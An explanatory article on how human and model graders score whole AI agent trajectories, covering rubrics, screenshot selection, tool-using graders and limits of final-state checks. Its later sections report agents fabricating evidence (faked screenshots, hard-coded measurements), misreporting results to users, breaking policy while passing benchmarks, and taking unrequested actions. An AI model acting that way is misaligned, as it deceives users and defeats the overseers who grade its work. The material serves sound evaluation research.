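# Holistic judgments of entire agent trajectories by human and model graders

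## What is a holistic judgment of a trajectory?

A holistic judgment of a trajectory is a single score or verdict on everything an AI agent did during a task. A person or a model gives it after the run has ended and can inspect the record of individual steps. Developers use these judgments to evaluate agents, select training data and train agents directly.

An *agent* here is a language model that works on a task by taking actions (calling a tool, clicking a button, typing a command) and reading the result of each action before taking the next. The *trajectory* is the full record of one run, in order: the task, the actions, their results and the final reply. It also includes the *reasoning text*, also called the chain of thought, which the model writes to itself before acting or answering, if the developer keeps it. The *grader* is the person or model that assigns the score.

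Companies use different words for the same things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for teams that test agents, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms and reserves "outcome" for the final state of the environment, such as the database, files or web pages the agent acts on. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the agent says it booked a flight but the database has no reservation, the run is a *false success*. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of developer documentation, uses "trace grading" for assigning any scores or labels to an agent's log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps, so the term covers both holistic judgments and labels on single steps.

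Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it attempt tasks many times. Each attempt receives a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour from high-reward attempts becomes more likely. A program can compute the reward, or a grader can supply it. When a grader supplies it, training does not penalize any faults the grader overlooks.

### Outcome and process supervision

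The terms *outcome supervision* and *process supervision* come from work on school mathematics, where a model's solution is a series of written lines ending in an answer. Outcome supervision is feedback that depends only on the result. Process supervision is feedback on the steps that led to it, and in its strict form each step gets its own mark.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. They trained one model only on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate full solutions written by people. The models gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitator. Among solutions that reached the right answer, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's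 and 11.4% of the imitator's. One such solution found the correct number of face masks but claimed that "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to see the error, or as high as 31.7% if one was enough. Uesato and colleagues noted that the distinction between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, so it also applies to agent trajectories.

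Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more feedback. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the team used the marks to train a reward model, which predicts how good a solution is. The model picked a correct solution from 1,860 attempts at each test problem 78.2% of the time, well ahead of a reward model trained on final answers. Both teams also gave safety reasons for supervising the process.

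A smaller experiment by Lightman and colleagues used a precursor of the holistic judgment. A large step-grading model labeled each whole solution correct if it accepted every step and incorrect otherwise. Reward models trained on these labels did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks, because the large model rejected solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps. Lightman and colleagues cautioned, though, that their dataset probably exaggerates the weakness of final-answer checks. The models trained on single labels did worse than those trained on a label for each step. Lightman and colleagues classified the single label as outcome supervision, but it depended on every step of the solution, even though it had the same format as a final-answer check.

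### One number from the whole run

The idea can be put in symbols. Write x for the task and

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, aₙ, sₙ₊₁)

for the trajectory, where each a is an action and each s is the state that the agent found before it or left behind. Reasoning text and the final reply count as actions here. Three kinds of grading then differ in what goes in and what comes out:

- a *final-state check* computes F(x, sₙ₊₁) = v, using only the condition in which the run left the environment;
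- a step-by-step grader returns a list (r₀, r₁, …, rₙ), where each r scores one action in the light of the task and the steps before it;
- a holistic grader computes J(x, τ) = v, one value from the task and the entire record.

The value v may be a verdict or a number. The grader assigns it once, at the end, as in outcome supervision, but it may depend on the whole trajectory, as in process supervision.

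*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of model graders for web and phone agents, defines trajectory-level and per-step evaluation with the same function, which scores each action given the instruction and the sequence of actions and states. In trajectory-level evaluation, the last action gets 1 for success or 0 for failure, and every earlier action gets 0. In per-step evaluation, an action gets 1 if it completes the task, a score of zero or more if it makes progress, and a negative score if it contributes nothing. Trajectory-level evaluation needs one query to the grading model, while per-step evaluation needs one query per step.

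Reinforcement-learning theory has its own version of the single late verdict. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied a learner that receives one binary label, good or bad, for each complete trajectory. The usual theory assumes a reward after every step that depends only on the current state and action. They dropped that assumption and supposed instead that the probability of a good label is

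P(good | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(τ))),

where φ(τ) is a list of numbers describing the trajectory and w is a set of weights that the learner does not know. Under this model they proved that learning is still possible, though their guarantee is weaker than the one for step-by-step rewards. The best behaviour may also depend on the history of the run as well as on the current state. That is natural for many workplace rules, where an action is acceptable only if another action came first.

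A grader's inputs and outputs do not determine what it responds to. Like a holistic grader, an outcome reward model takes in a complete solution and returns one score. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as p = ORM(q, x), where q is the problem, x is the solution and p is a probability. The outcome reward model has a different target, because its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. But the target does not fully determine what a grader responds to either. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of their outcome-trained reward models matched human marks on the steps more often (85%) than the final-answer labels (77%).

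Graders can also ignore parts of a trajectory or never receive them. In most of their experiments, Pan and colleagues gave the grader the list of actions but only the last screenshot, because earlier screenshots had not improved its accuracy in preliminary tests. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), model graders scored how well runs had proceeded without seeing how they ended. The scores of four graders with 4 to 14 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) gave no detectable help in predicting a later consequence, beyond what the outcome and cost of the run already revealed. The scores of a grader with 32 billion parameters, which read the same trajectories, did help. The definition therefore says only that a judgment "may depend on the path", because a grader with access to the steps may not use them.

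### A refund without the eligibility check

The running example comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which simulates a customer-support desk with a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check that the order is eligible, refund the authorised amount and reply. The software does not enforce this sequence, so the refund tool pays out even if the agent has not checked eligibility. Mohammadi says a real payments system would do the same.

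Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a full-price order, and the agent does everything except check eligibility. The order happens to be eligible, so the customer receives the right amount, the database ends up as it should, and the reply is identical to what a careful agent would have sent. Skipping the check is a *silent fault*, meaning a wrong or forbidden step that leaves the required end state intact.

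| Grader | Run with the check | Run without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Pass | Pass |
| Step-by-step grader | Six steps approved | Four steps approved, the refund rejected |
| Holistic grader | Pass | Fail, if it notices the gap and treats the check as mandatory; otherwise pass |

The final-state check cannot distinguish the two runs. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard example of such a check for customer service, in which a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state that people annotated beforehand. According to *Counsel* (2026), the benchmark also checks whether the agent told the customer certain required things, such as a price. The careless agent passes this check too. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the final-state rule for its own tests but acknowledges in a footnote that the rule does not account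 for properties of the trajectory such as efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

A final-state check also differs from a model that reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Mohammadi tests a grader of the second kind, called an "outcome judge". It has no access to the database, so it can miss even a wrong refund amount if the reply sounds right.

The fault is hard for a step-by-step grader to mark because it is an omission. The record has no line for the missing check, so the grader has to mark down the refund, the first action that was wrong to take without it. A holistic grader doesn't have to assign the fault to a step, but it does have to decide how much the fault matters, and two reasonable people could disagree about that. Anthropic's guide warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designers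 did not foresee, and it recommends grading the product over the path in most cases. Yet the guide's example of a refund test requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, as well as a check that the refund went through. The eligibility rule should be treated like the identity rule. An agent that skips the eligibility check got this refund right by luck, and the company wants the check because the next customer may not be eligible.

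### Forms of the verdict

The simplest holistic judgment is pass or fail, as in the trajectory-level evaluations of Pan and colleagues. A binary verdict is easy to compare with the result of a benchmark's own test, but when the grader passes a lucky success, the verdict doesn't distinguish it from a clean one.

Scales allow finer distinctions. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), on agents that repair software, scores a finished run against a list of criteria and adds up the results,

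score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K,

where each q is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the full trajectory meets one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Two failed repairs can then get different scores if one agent came closer to the faulty code. Under a weighted sum, however, the skipped eligibility check costs the agent only the weight of the criterion it breaks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, use a scale from 1 to 5 but follow a stricter rule when the question is whether an agent should have refused a harmful request: the worst unsafe episode in the run determines the label. A support desk that applied the same rule to its refund procedure would fail the careless run outright.

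How much the arithmetic matters shows in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones. A model reads the goal, every action and every screen, and the score is

R = ½ · (N_done / N_nec) + ½ · (N_nec / T),

where N_nec is the number of sub-goals the grader considers necessary, N_done the number the agent reached and T the number of steps it took. The second term discourages detours. Now apply the formula to the refund desk, for which nobody designed it, and count each of the six required actions as one sub-goal and one step. The careful run scores 1.00. The run without the check reaches five of six sub-goals in five steps and scores about 1.02, because the step it saved is worth more than the sub-goal it missed. A cap on the second term would reverse the order. Here the grader has read everything and correctly noted the omission, and the careless run still comes out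 ahead.

The third form is a comparison. Wang and colleagues show a grader two trajectories for the same task, produced with the same tools available, and ask which is better. *ARBOR* (2026), on agents that search for information, turns comparisons into scores. There are too many pairs of runs to compare them all, so the grader compares runs that are adjacent in a provisional ranking and some that are far apart, and each run's score is its average over those comparisons. The grader doesn't need an absolute standard to compare runs, but this also means a comparison can't show that a run was acceptable, since the grader will still prefer one of two runs that both issued a refund without checking eligibility.

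### Four uses

The oldest use is to measure how often an agent succeeds, or to check whether a new version is worse than the last. Anthropic's guide recommends using programs as graders wherever they can do the job, models where the task needs more flexibility, and people mainly to calibrate the models, since human grading is slow and expensive.

A second use is filtering training data. Developers often improve an agent by training it to imitate good runs, but a filter based only on outcomes also admits runs that succeeded by luck. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a filter that admits a run only if its outcome is correct and a model grader gives its process an average score of at least 0.65 out of 1. If the rubric covers the eligibility check, such a filter could exclude the careless refund, though that run might still average above 0.65 if the rest of it was done well.

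When an agent tries a task several times, a grader can also pick which run to keep, as Lightman and colleagues did with mathematical solutions. Pan and colleagues used a grader's verdict to decide when an agent should reflect on a failure and try again. This raised the success rate of a web agent built on GPT-4 by up to 29% in relative terms, without access to the benchmark's own tests during the attempts. Choosing among finished runs is of limited use when actions take effect in the world, because a refund that has gone out, for example, is hard to take back.

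The fourth use is as a reward. *Orchard* (2026), which trains software agents, uses holistic judgments because hidden tests "cannot tell a robust fix from a lucky one". A model scores each whole trajectory on seven aspects of its process, as independently as possible of whether the tests passed, and a fixed weighted average combines the scores. *SeekJudge* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate computers, and gives every step of a run an equal share of the credit or blame. For the phone agents in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, the grader scores the run and also rates each action as necessary, harmless but useless, or harmful, because a single score can show that an attempt failed without showing which step was at fault.

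## How does a grader turn a long record into one score?

The runs collected for *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate desktop computers, average 55 steps and go up to 149. Each step comes with a screenshot, the agent's reasoning text, a description of the action and the code that performed it. Whoever builds a grader for whole trajectories has to decide how much of this record to show it, what to ask and how to turn the answers into a score. These decisions matter even when the underlying model stays the same. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt two older graders on the same model as its own grader, and the three still differed in how well they agreed with people.

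### What the grader sees

The two older graders, both for web agents, use nearly opposite evidence. The WebVoyager grader (He et al., 2024) reads screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its list of actions. WebJudge (Xue et al., 2025) reads the complete list of actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer, because the answer may describe things that never happened. That protects WebJudge from an agent's false claims but also hides what the agent told the user. In one run from Rosset and colleagues' study, the agent found the right page of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps and extracted their names, but never gave them to the user. A grader that doesn't see the final answer could easily miss that omission.

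Some parts of the record need translating before a grader can understand them. A command such as click(125, 61) gives only a screen position, so Wang and colleagues drew each action onto its screenshot for both human and model graders. In *SeekJudge*, a model identifies the button or field under the pointer and writes that element's name into the record.

### How the record is shortened

The simplest approach is to send the grader the whole record in a single request. Wang and colleagues chose this after trying two other designs. The first asked a model separately whether each step worked toward each subgoal of the task. A typical run has 55 steps and 9 subgoals, so that question alone could take about 500 requests. The second needed only one request per step, but each request included the answers to the earlier ones, so the requests had to run in sequence and took much longer. In the final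 design, a request can contain hundreds of screenshots and up to 500 megabytes of data. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle it. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the length of the text. At list prices, grading a run this way costs about 80 cents with the largest GPT-5.6 model at its highest reasoning setting, and about 5 cents with the smallest.

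A grader that receives the whole record can still overlook the decisive evidence. *SeekJudge* tested this by always including the decisive screenshot and adding a growing number of other images around it. It measured F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that succeeded with the share of successful runs that the grader accepted. F1 fell when the extra images came from the same trajectory, but not when they were meaningless noise that took up the same amount of space. Length alone therefore does not explain the errors, and the likelier cause is that similar screens compete for the model's attention.

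Keeping only the last few screenshots avoids this and takes little compute. Pan and colleagues' grader usually received one, and WebVoyager's grader keeps the last 30 by default when a run is too long. This works if the final screens show everything that matters. In the refund desk example, a grader given only the payment and the reply could not tell whether the agent had checked eligibility first.

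WebJudge selects screenshots by relevance instead of position. A model extracts the key points of the task and rates every screenshot for relevance, and the grader receives the highest-rated ones. Evidence from early in the record can therefore reach the grader. But the screenshots for all the task's requirements are ranked together, so if one requirement fills many screens and another appears on only one, the grader may not receive the screenshot for the second.

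Microsoft's Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, selects screenshots separately for each success criterion, so every requirement gets its own evidence. It can miss anything that no criterion mentions. Selected screenshots are also weak evidence that something did *not* happen. If none of them shows an eligibility check, the agent may have skipped it or the selection may have missed it. The Universal Verifier and WebJudge both also supply the full list of actions, which helps to settle such cases.

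*SeekJudge* replaces most of the images with text. One model role compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines, which form a timeline. Another role reads the timeline and, where evidence is missing, picks one screenshot and asks a specific question about it, for up to eight rounds. No role receives more than two images at once. The weak point is the timeline, because nothing prompts a question about a detail it leaves out.

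In *MyPCBench* (2026), the grader judges one criterion at a time and receives the entire action history and every screenshot each time. Tasks have 6.5 criteria on average, so the grader reads a typical run six or seven times. The grader is a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### What the grader is asked

People disagree about whether an agent has completed a task. If a user asks where a conference takes place, must the agent mention a secondary venue in another country? If the user names one booking site, may the agent use another? Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that such a user cares about the main purpose of the request and forgives small things, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an invented fact or a purchase that nobody requested.

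In *OSReward*, a collection of 1,019 labelled runs for testing graders, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instruct both human annotators and model graders to fail any answer that the agent did not obtain or verify through the computer, even if it is correct. For example, an agent that correctly recalled a price from its training data without checking it would fail.

Many graders divide the question into a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. This makes the verdict easier to inspect, but a bad rubric can cause more errors than a bad reading of the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics produced about half of their system's improvement. In one of their examples, the user wants a live music event in Nashville and songs by the artists who perform there. An early rubric also included criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links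 to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent failed with 5 points out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 when those three criteria were removed.

A grader can also err by counting one mistake several times. One agent was asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, and it chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. It should lose points for that choice, but not again for reporting Timberlake's net worth. Rosset and colleagues therefore judge each criterion by what the agent knew at that point. They also write the rubric before the grader sees the run, because when a model wrote the rubric and graded the run in one request, it tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done.

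The ban on invented criteria would exclude the eligibility check from a rubric based only on a customer's refund request, because the customer does not ask for that check. For the rubric to include it, the company would have to put its written procedure in the task description.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues describe the Universal Verifier as a sequence of ten steps:

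1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone. It marks some criteria as conditional, for example when the cost of a seat matters only if a direct flight exists.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, the program keeps a fixed number of the highest-rated screenshots. If two tie, it prefers the later one.
4. A model extracts the evidence that each selected screenshot offers on its criterion.
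5. A model uses this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply. The others drop out of the score.
6. A model compares the assumptions behind the rubric with what the screenshots show. A product that the rubric takes for granted may no longer exist, for instance. This step also yields a preliminary score based on the agent's actions and text, without screenshots.
7. A model scores the rubric again with the visual evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
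8. A model searches for unrequested actions with real consequences.
9. A model decides whether the user's goal was achieved.
10. A model locates each failure in the run and assigns it one of 24 codes.

The two rounds of scoring in steps 6 and 7 help expose claims that the agent made up. A model that scores with the screenshots in view may supply evidence that the agent never used, so a gap between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. In one case, the agent had opened a paper that reported a 2.8% improvement but told the user it was 6.2%.

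A typical run with 47 screenshots and 3 criteria needed 65 requests, though most of them can run at the same time. The instructions to the models come to about 2,000 lines. Rosset and colleagues intend the system to catch every relevant screenshot, but steps 2 and 3 discard most screenshots based on a model's rating, so it could still miss some.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

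r = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N),

where e is the number of points earned on a criterion, m is the maximum, and the sums include only the criteria that apply. The outcome verdict is a separate yes or no. The two can differ because the process score does not penalize failures outside the agent's control, such as a login wall without a password, a site that is down or a product that has sold out. It does penalize avoidable ones, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information, skipping a required step or giving up after one attempt.

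### A login wall

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest two-person tent with at least four stars in an online shop and put it in the cart. The rubric gives 3 points for searching with the right filters, 4 for identifying the cheapest tent that qualifies, and 3 for adding it to the cart. In three of the four runs below, the shop requires a login to add anything to the cart, and the agent has no password. The point values are illustrative, but the scoring follows the Universal Verifier's rules.

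| Run | Search (3) | Choice (4) | Cart (3) | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No login wall, right tent in the cart | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | Success |
| Login wall, agent reports it | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | Failure |
| Login wall, agent claims the tent is in the cart | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 | Failure |
| Login wall, agent chose a dearer tent and reports the wall | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.70 | Failure |

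In the second run, the agent did everything it could, but the user still has no tent in the cart. This run would rank level with the third, in which the agent lied about the result, if only the outcome verdict counted, and level with the first if only the process score did. A developer who needs a single number has to decide which of these distinctions to give up. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success when they need a yes or no, so the third and fourth runs fail on both measures.

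In the fourth run, the rule on blocked criteria gives the agent full points for the cart, which it never reached, and these points partly offset the penalty for the wrong tent. If the score left out the blocked criterion, as it does inapplicable conditional criteria, it would be 4/7, or 0.57. The rules also don't clearly separate an agent that reports an obstacle from one that gives up too soon. An agent that finds another route to the right result succeeds on both measures, but one that reports the obstacle without looking for another route can still earn full process credit.

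In step 8, the Universal Verifier searches the run separately for unrequested actions that the rubric doesn't cover. For example, when a user asked for a comparison of shipping costs for a car part, the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. No sensible rubric for a comparison would include a line about leaving the cart alone. The verifier lowers the process score according to how serious such actions are, and almost always marks the outcome as a failure.

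When a model plays the customer in a test, the agent can also fail because the simulated customer behaves incoherently. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model grader for the agent and another for the simulated user, and also checks the final state.

### Combining several answers

After a grader has answered every question about a run, its answers still have to be combined into one score. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the model labels every step, and a fixed rule computes the score from those labels. A subgoal counts as complete if at least one step completed it, and the run's score is the share of subgoals completed. *SeekJudge* rates each run from 0 to 100 on seven scales, including progress toward the goal, redundancy of the path, and the reliability of the evidence for success and for failure. A small statistical model combines the seven ratings into one number, which is compared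 with a threshold to reach a verdict.

Model graders can also give different answers to the same question. The Universal Verifier can repeat steps 7 to 9 several times, then take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome. But all the repetitions use the same rubric, so combining their results cannot correct for a poor one. When Rosset and colleagues ran identical instructions several times, agreement with human outcome labels varied between 0.64 and 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, and they attributed the variation to differences in the rubrics.

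The process score can also inform the outcome verdict. Rosset and colleagues let Claude Code, an AI coding agent, continue to improve the version a human expert had written. Its most effective change was to show the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome. If the score is 95% or more, that model must name a specific critical problem, such as the login wall in the tent example, before it can fail the run. This makes the model less likely to fail a run over a trivial flaw, but it also makes the two scores less independent, so an error in the rubric can affect both.

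### Graders that inspect the environment

All the graders described so far depend on a recording. A screenshot of a spreadsheet may not show the formula in a cell, and an agent's report that it saved a file doesn't prove that the file exists. A grader with tools can open the spreadsheet and check the formula. Zhuge and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as "Agent-as-a-Judge", and the early tests focused on narrow areas such as code.

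*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of graders that use tools, with 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories from web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to recreate the final state. The grader could then explore that environment with tools before giving its verdict. For search tasks, it could consult the web.

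Two models scored higher with tools than without them. GPT-5-mini, at a low reasoning setting, improved from an F1 of 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest for slide presentations, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest for Postgres databases, at 2 and 6. Graders also did better when they could take more turns with the tools. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at the medium setting and 73.8 at the high one.

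The results from Shi and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that a weaker model with tools can match the best models without them. In the main comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, lower than DeepSeek with tools but higher than GPT-5-mini with tools. The comparison did not include Gemini with tools, so it does not show how much a stronger model would gain from them.

Replay also limits where the method works. Shi and colleagues removed office tasks whose final state changed between replays, and search tasks whose answers go out of date quickly. A company could not replay a refund against its live payment system, but it could let the grader read the database to confirm that the right amount was refunded. The grader would still need the record to discover that the agent had skipped the eligibility check. If the grader looked up the order and found the order eligible,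 it might become more willing to excuse the agent.

### Graders trained for the purpose

Most of these systems give instructions to a general-purpose model. Others train a smaller model specifically to grade, mainly because a developer may need millions of verdicts. *SeekJudge* first used about 20 trajectories that a person had scored in detail to refine the instructions for larger models. The larger models then graded runs from 10,905 tasks, and a model with 9 billion parameters learned to imitate their work in every role. Summarizing a step does not depend on later steps, so this grader can summarize while the agent is still working and leave only the final assessment until after the run.

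Sun and colleagues trained two graders, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on nearly 100,000 judgments with written reasons, none of them labelled by people. They first trained the graders on general grading, then focused on false successes (failures graded as successes), the most common error among other model graders. The graders cost 30 to 60 times less to run than the most reliable commercial models. Both projects depend on labels from other models, so the small graders may learn those models' mistakes.

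### How people grade a trajectory

Human annotators face the same long records, and developers use their labels to measure model graders. For *OSReward*, annotators replayed each run on a purpose-built website and read every screenshot, thought and action before giving a verdict. They also recorded what had gone wrong in runs they judged failures, and rated those they judged successes on efficiency and on how well the actions matched the user's intention. Three people labelled each run independently. A unanimous verdict was final; otherwise, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided. The reviewers could overrule the majority if a lone annotator had spotted a hidden error.

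Wang and colleagues wanted labels for every step, which takes far longer. Their annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on a task, following written guidelines that set the order of the questions and explained how to treat awkward cases. For example, checking a subgoal that is already complete usually does not count as progress. At first, reviewers commented on the annotators' labels, but they struggled to give thorough feedback on so much material. The team then required reviewers to label the run themselves before seeing the annotator's labels. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to revise their labels. The project took more than 5,000 hours for 305 tasks, or over 16 hours each. *OSReward* took about 800 hours for 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes each, including the work of all three annotators and the reviews.

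In part of Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators practised on ten runs with known answers, then judged each test run from the task, the unscored rubric and the trajectory. They next read the scores and verdict from the Universal Verifier, a model grader, and said whether they agreed. They changed about one in six of their outcome verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One annotator explained that a methodical run had looked convincing until they read in the Universal Verifier's output that a cheaper car was still visible in the search results. Such corrections probably make the labels more accurate but also less independent of the Universal Verifier, so its agreement with the revised labels is weaker evidence of its accuracy than its agreement with the original ones.

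## How does it differ from checking the final state?

A person or model grading a finished run can judge separately whether the agent reached the right result and whether it followed a sound procedure. A final-state check covers only the result. The table gives the verdict each method should return in the four possible cases, assuming the holistic grader has instructions to enforce the procedure.

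| | Sound procedure | Unsound procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | Final-state check: pass. Holistic judgment: pass. | Final-state check: pass. Holistic judgment: fail. |
| Wrong result | Final-state check: fail. Holistic judgment: fail, perhaps with credit for the procedure. | Final-state check: fail. Holistic judgment: fail. |

In the refund example, the careful refund belongs in the top left cell and the refund without an eligibility check belongs in the top right. If the agent follows every step but the payment system is down, the run belongs in the bottom left. If the agent skips the check and pays the wrong amount, the run belongs in the bottom right.

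The two methods therefore differ mainly when an agent reaches the right result through an unsound procedure. They can also differ on the run with the payment failure if the grader scores the process separately, as the Universal Verifier does. Both methods make mistakes, so a disagreement may mean that the agent broke the procedure, that the program tested for the wrong thing, or that the grader misread the record.

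### Right results from unsound procedures

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how many successes on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, involve a broken procedure. They ran three models four times on each task in the benchmark's retail and airline domains. A model grader, GPT-5, then read each transcript together with the company's policy and the expected solution, and checked six conditions:

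- the agent's actions complied with the policy;
- its statements about the policy were accurate;
- it had really done what it claimed to have done;
- it reported prices, dates and other data correctly;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered the customer's direct questions, or explained why it could not.

A run counts as a success under this stricter standard only if

U′ = U · I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄ · I₅ · I₆ = 1,

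where U is 1 if the benchmark passed the run and each I is 1 if the agent met that condition. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if the benchmark passed it but the agent failed at least one condition.

| Agent | Domain | Benchmark success rate | Success rate with all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
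| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter standard also changes how models rank. In the retail domain, Mistral's model scores higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but lower once all six conditions apply. Consistency drops even more. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks by the benchmark's measure, but at only 24% by the stricter one.

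These rates cover much more than forbidden actions. In the airline domain, policy breaches made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Many of the other violations were false statements to the customer, such as invented flight details or a wrong refund calculation. Comparing databases misses those too, because what the agent tells the customer doesn't change the database. But a company that worries only about forbidden actions should expect a lower rate than the one in the table. The six conditions also count equally, so misstating a rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does.

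Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the agent, so most of the violations the grader reported are probably real. They reviewed only runs that the grader had flagged, so they could not estimate how many violations it missed. They also found faults in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry out the action, and some of these runs passed by accident.

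Software repair has a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, passes a repair if the project's tests pass, however the agent arrived at it. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 of the benchmark's tasks, using a program instead of a model grader. The program labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, and merges other successful runs on the same task into a map of known solutions. It then scores a run by how well it matches the map and whether the agent worked in a sensible order. 122 runs (10.7%) scored below the cutoff, and the paper calls these "lucky passes". The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

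Of the 122 runs, 61 best fit the description of a right result reached by an unsound procedure, or about 5% of all the successes. In 42 of these, the agent repeated similar attempts until one worked, and in 19 it made a quick fix without verifying it. Another 41 runs were partial repairs that passed because the tests had gaps, so the result itself was probably wrong and better tests could have caught it. In 15 runs the agent took an unusual but valid route, which is hardly luck, and in the last 5 it explored far more than it needed to. The program assigned these categories automatically, so the counts are approximate. It also doesn't treat behaviour as wasteful if it appears in the map, so it can miss a bad habit that is common among successful runs.

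Sometimes an agent fabricates the evidence of success. *WeaveBench* (2026) gives agents long tasks that require both a graphical desktop and a command line. A model grader inspected each trajectory for nine kinds of shortcut, including faked screenshots and hard-coded measurements. For comparison, a model that saw only the finished files graded the same runs. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 33.3% when the grader inspected the trajectory and 53.5% when it saw only the files. Across the four OpenAI models in the comparison, the gap ranged from 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points. The files-only grader was a model, not a program testing the state, so these figures don't measure what a final-state check would miss, but they suggest that finished work alone is weak evidence when an agent can forge it.

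### When the check is wrong

Final-state checks also fail runs that should pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models labelled every run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

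Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the check rejected its solution. For example, WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. In the other seven cases the task was broken. One task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The check correctly recorded that the agent had not reached the goal in such cases, but the failure was not evidence about the agent's ability.

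The error rate varied with the benchmark. WebArena's checks wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs. WorkArena, whose checks read specific records and fields in business software, had no detected errors in 24 runs, though a sample that small can't rule out a 10% error rate. Checks that read the state directly can also be wrong. OSWorld's checks read a desktop machine's files and settings, yet 8 of 57 recorded failures were valid solutions. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit doesn't show how often a check passes a run it should fail.

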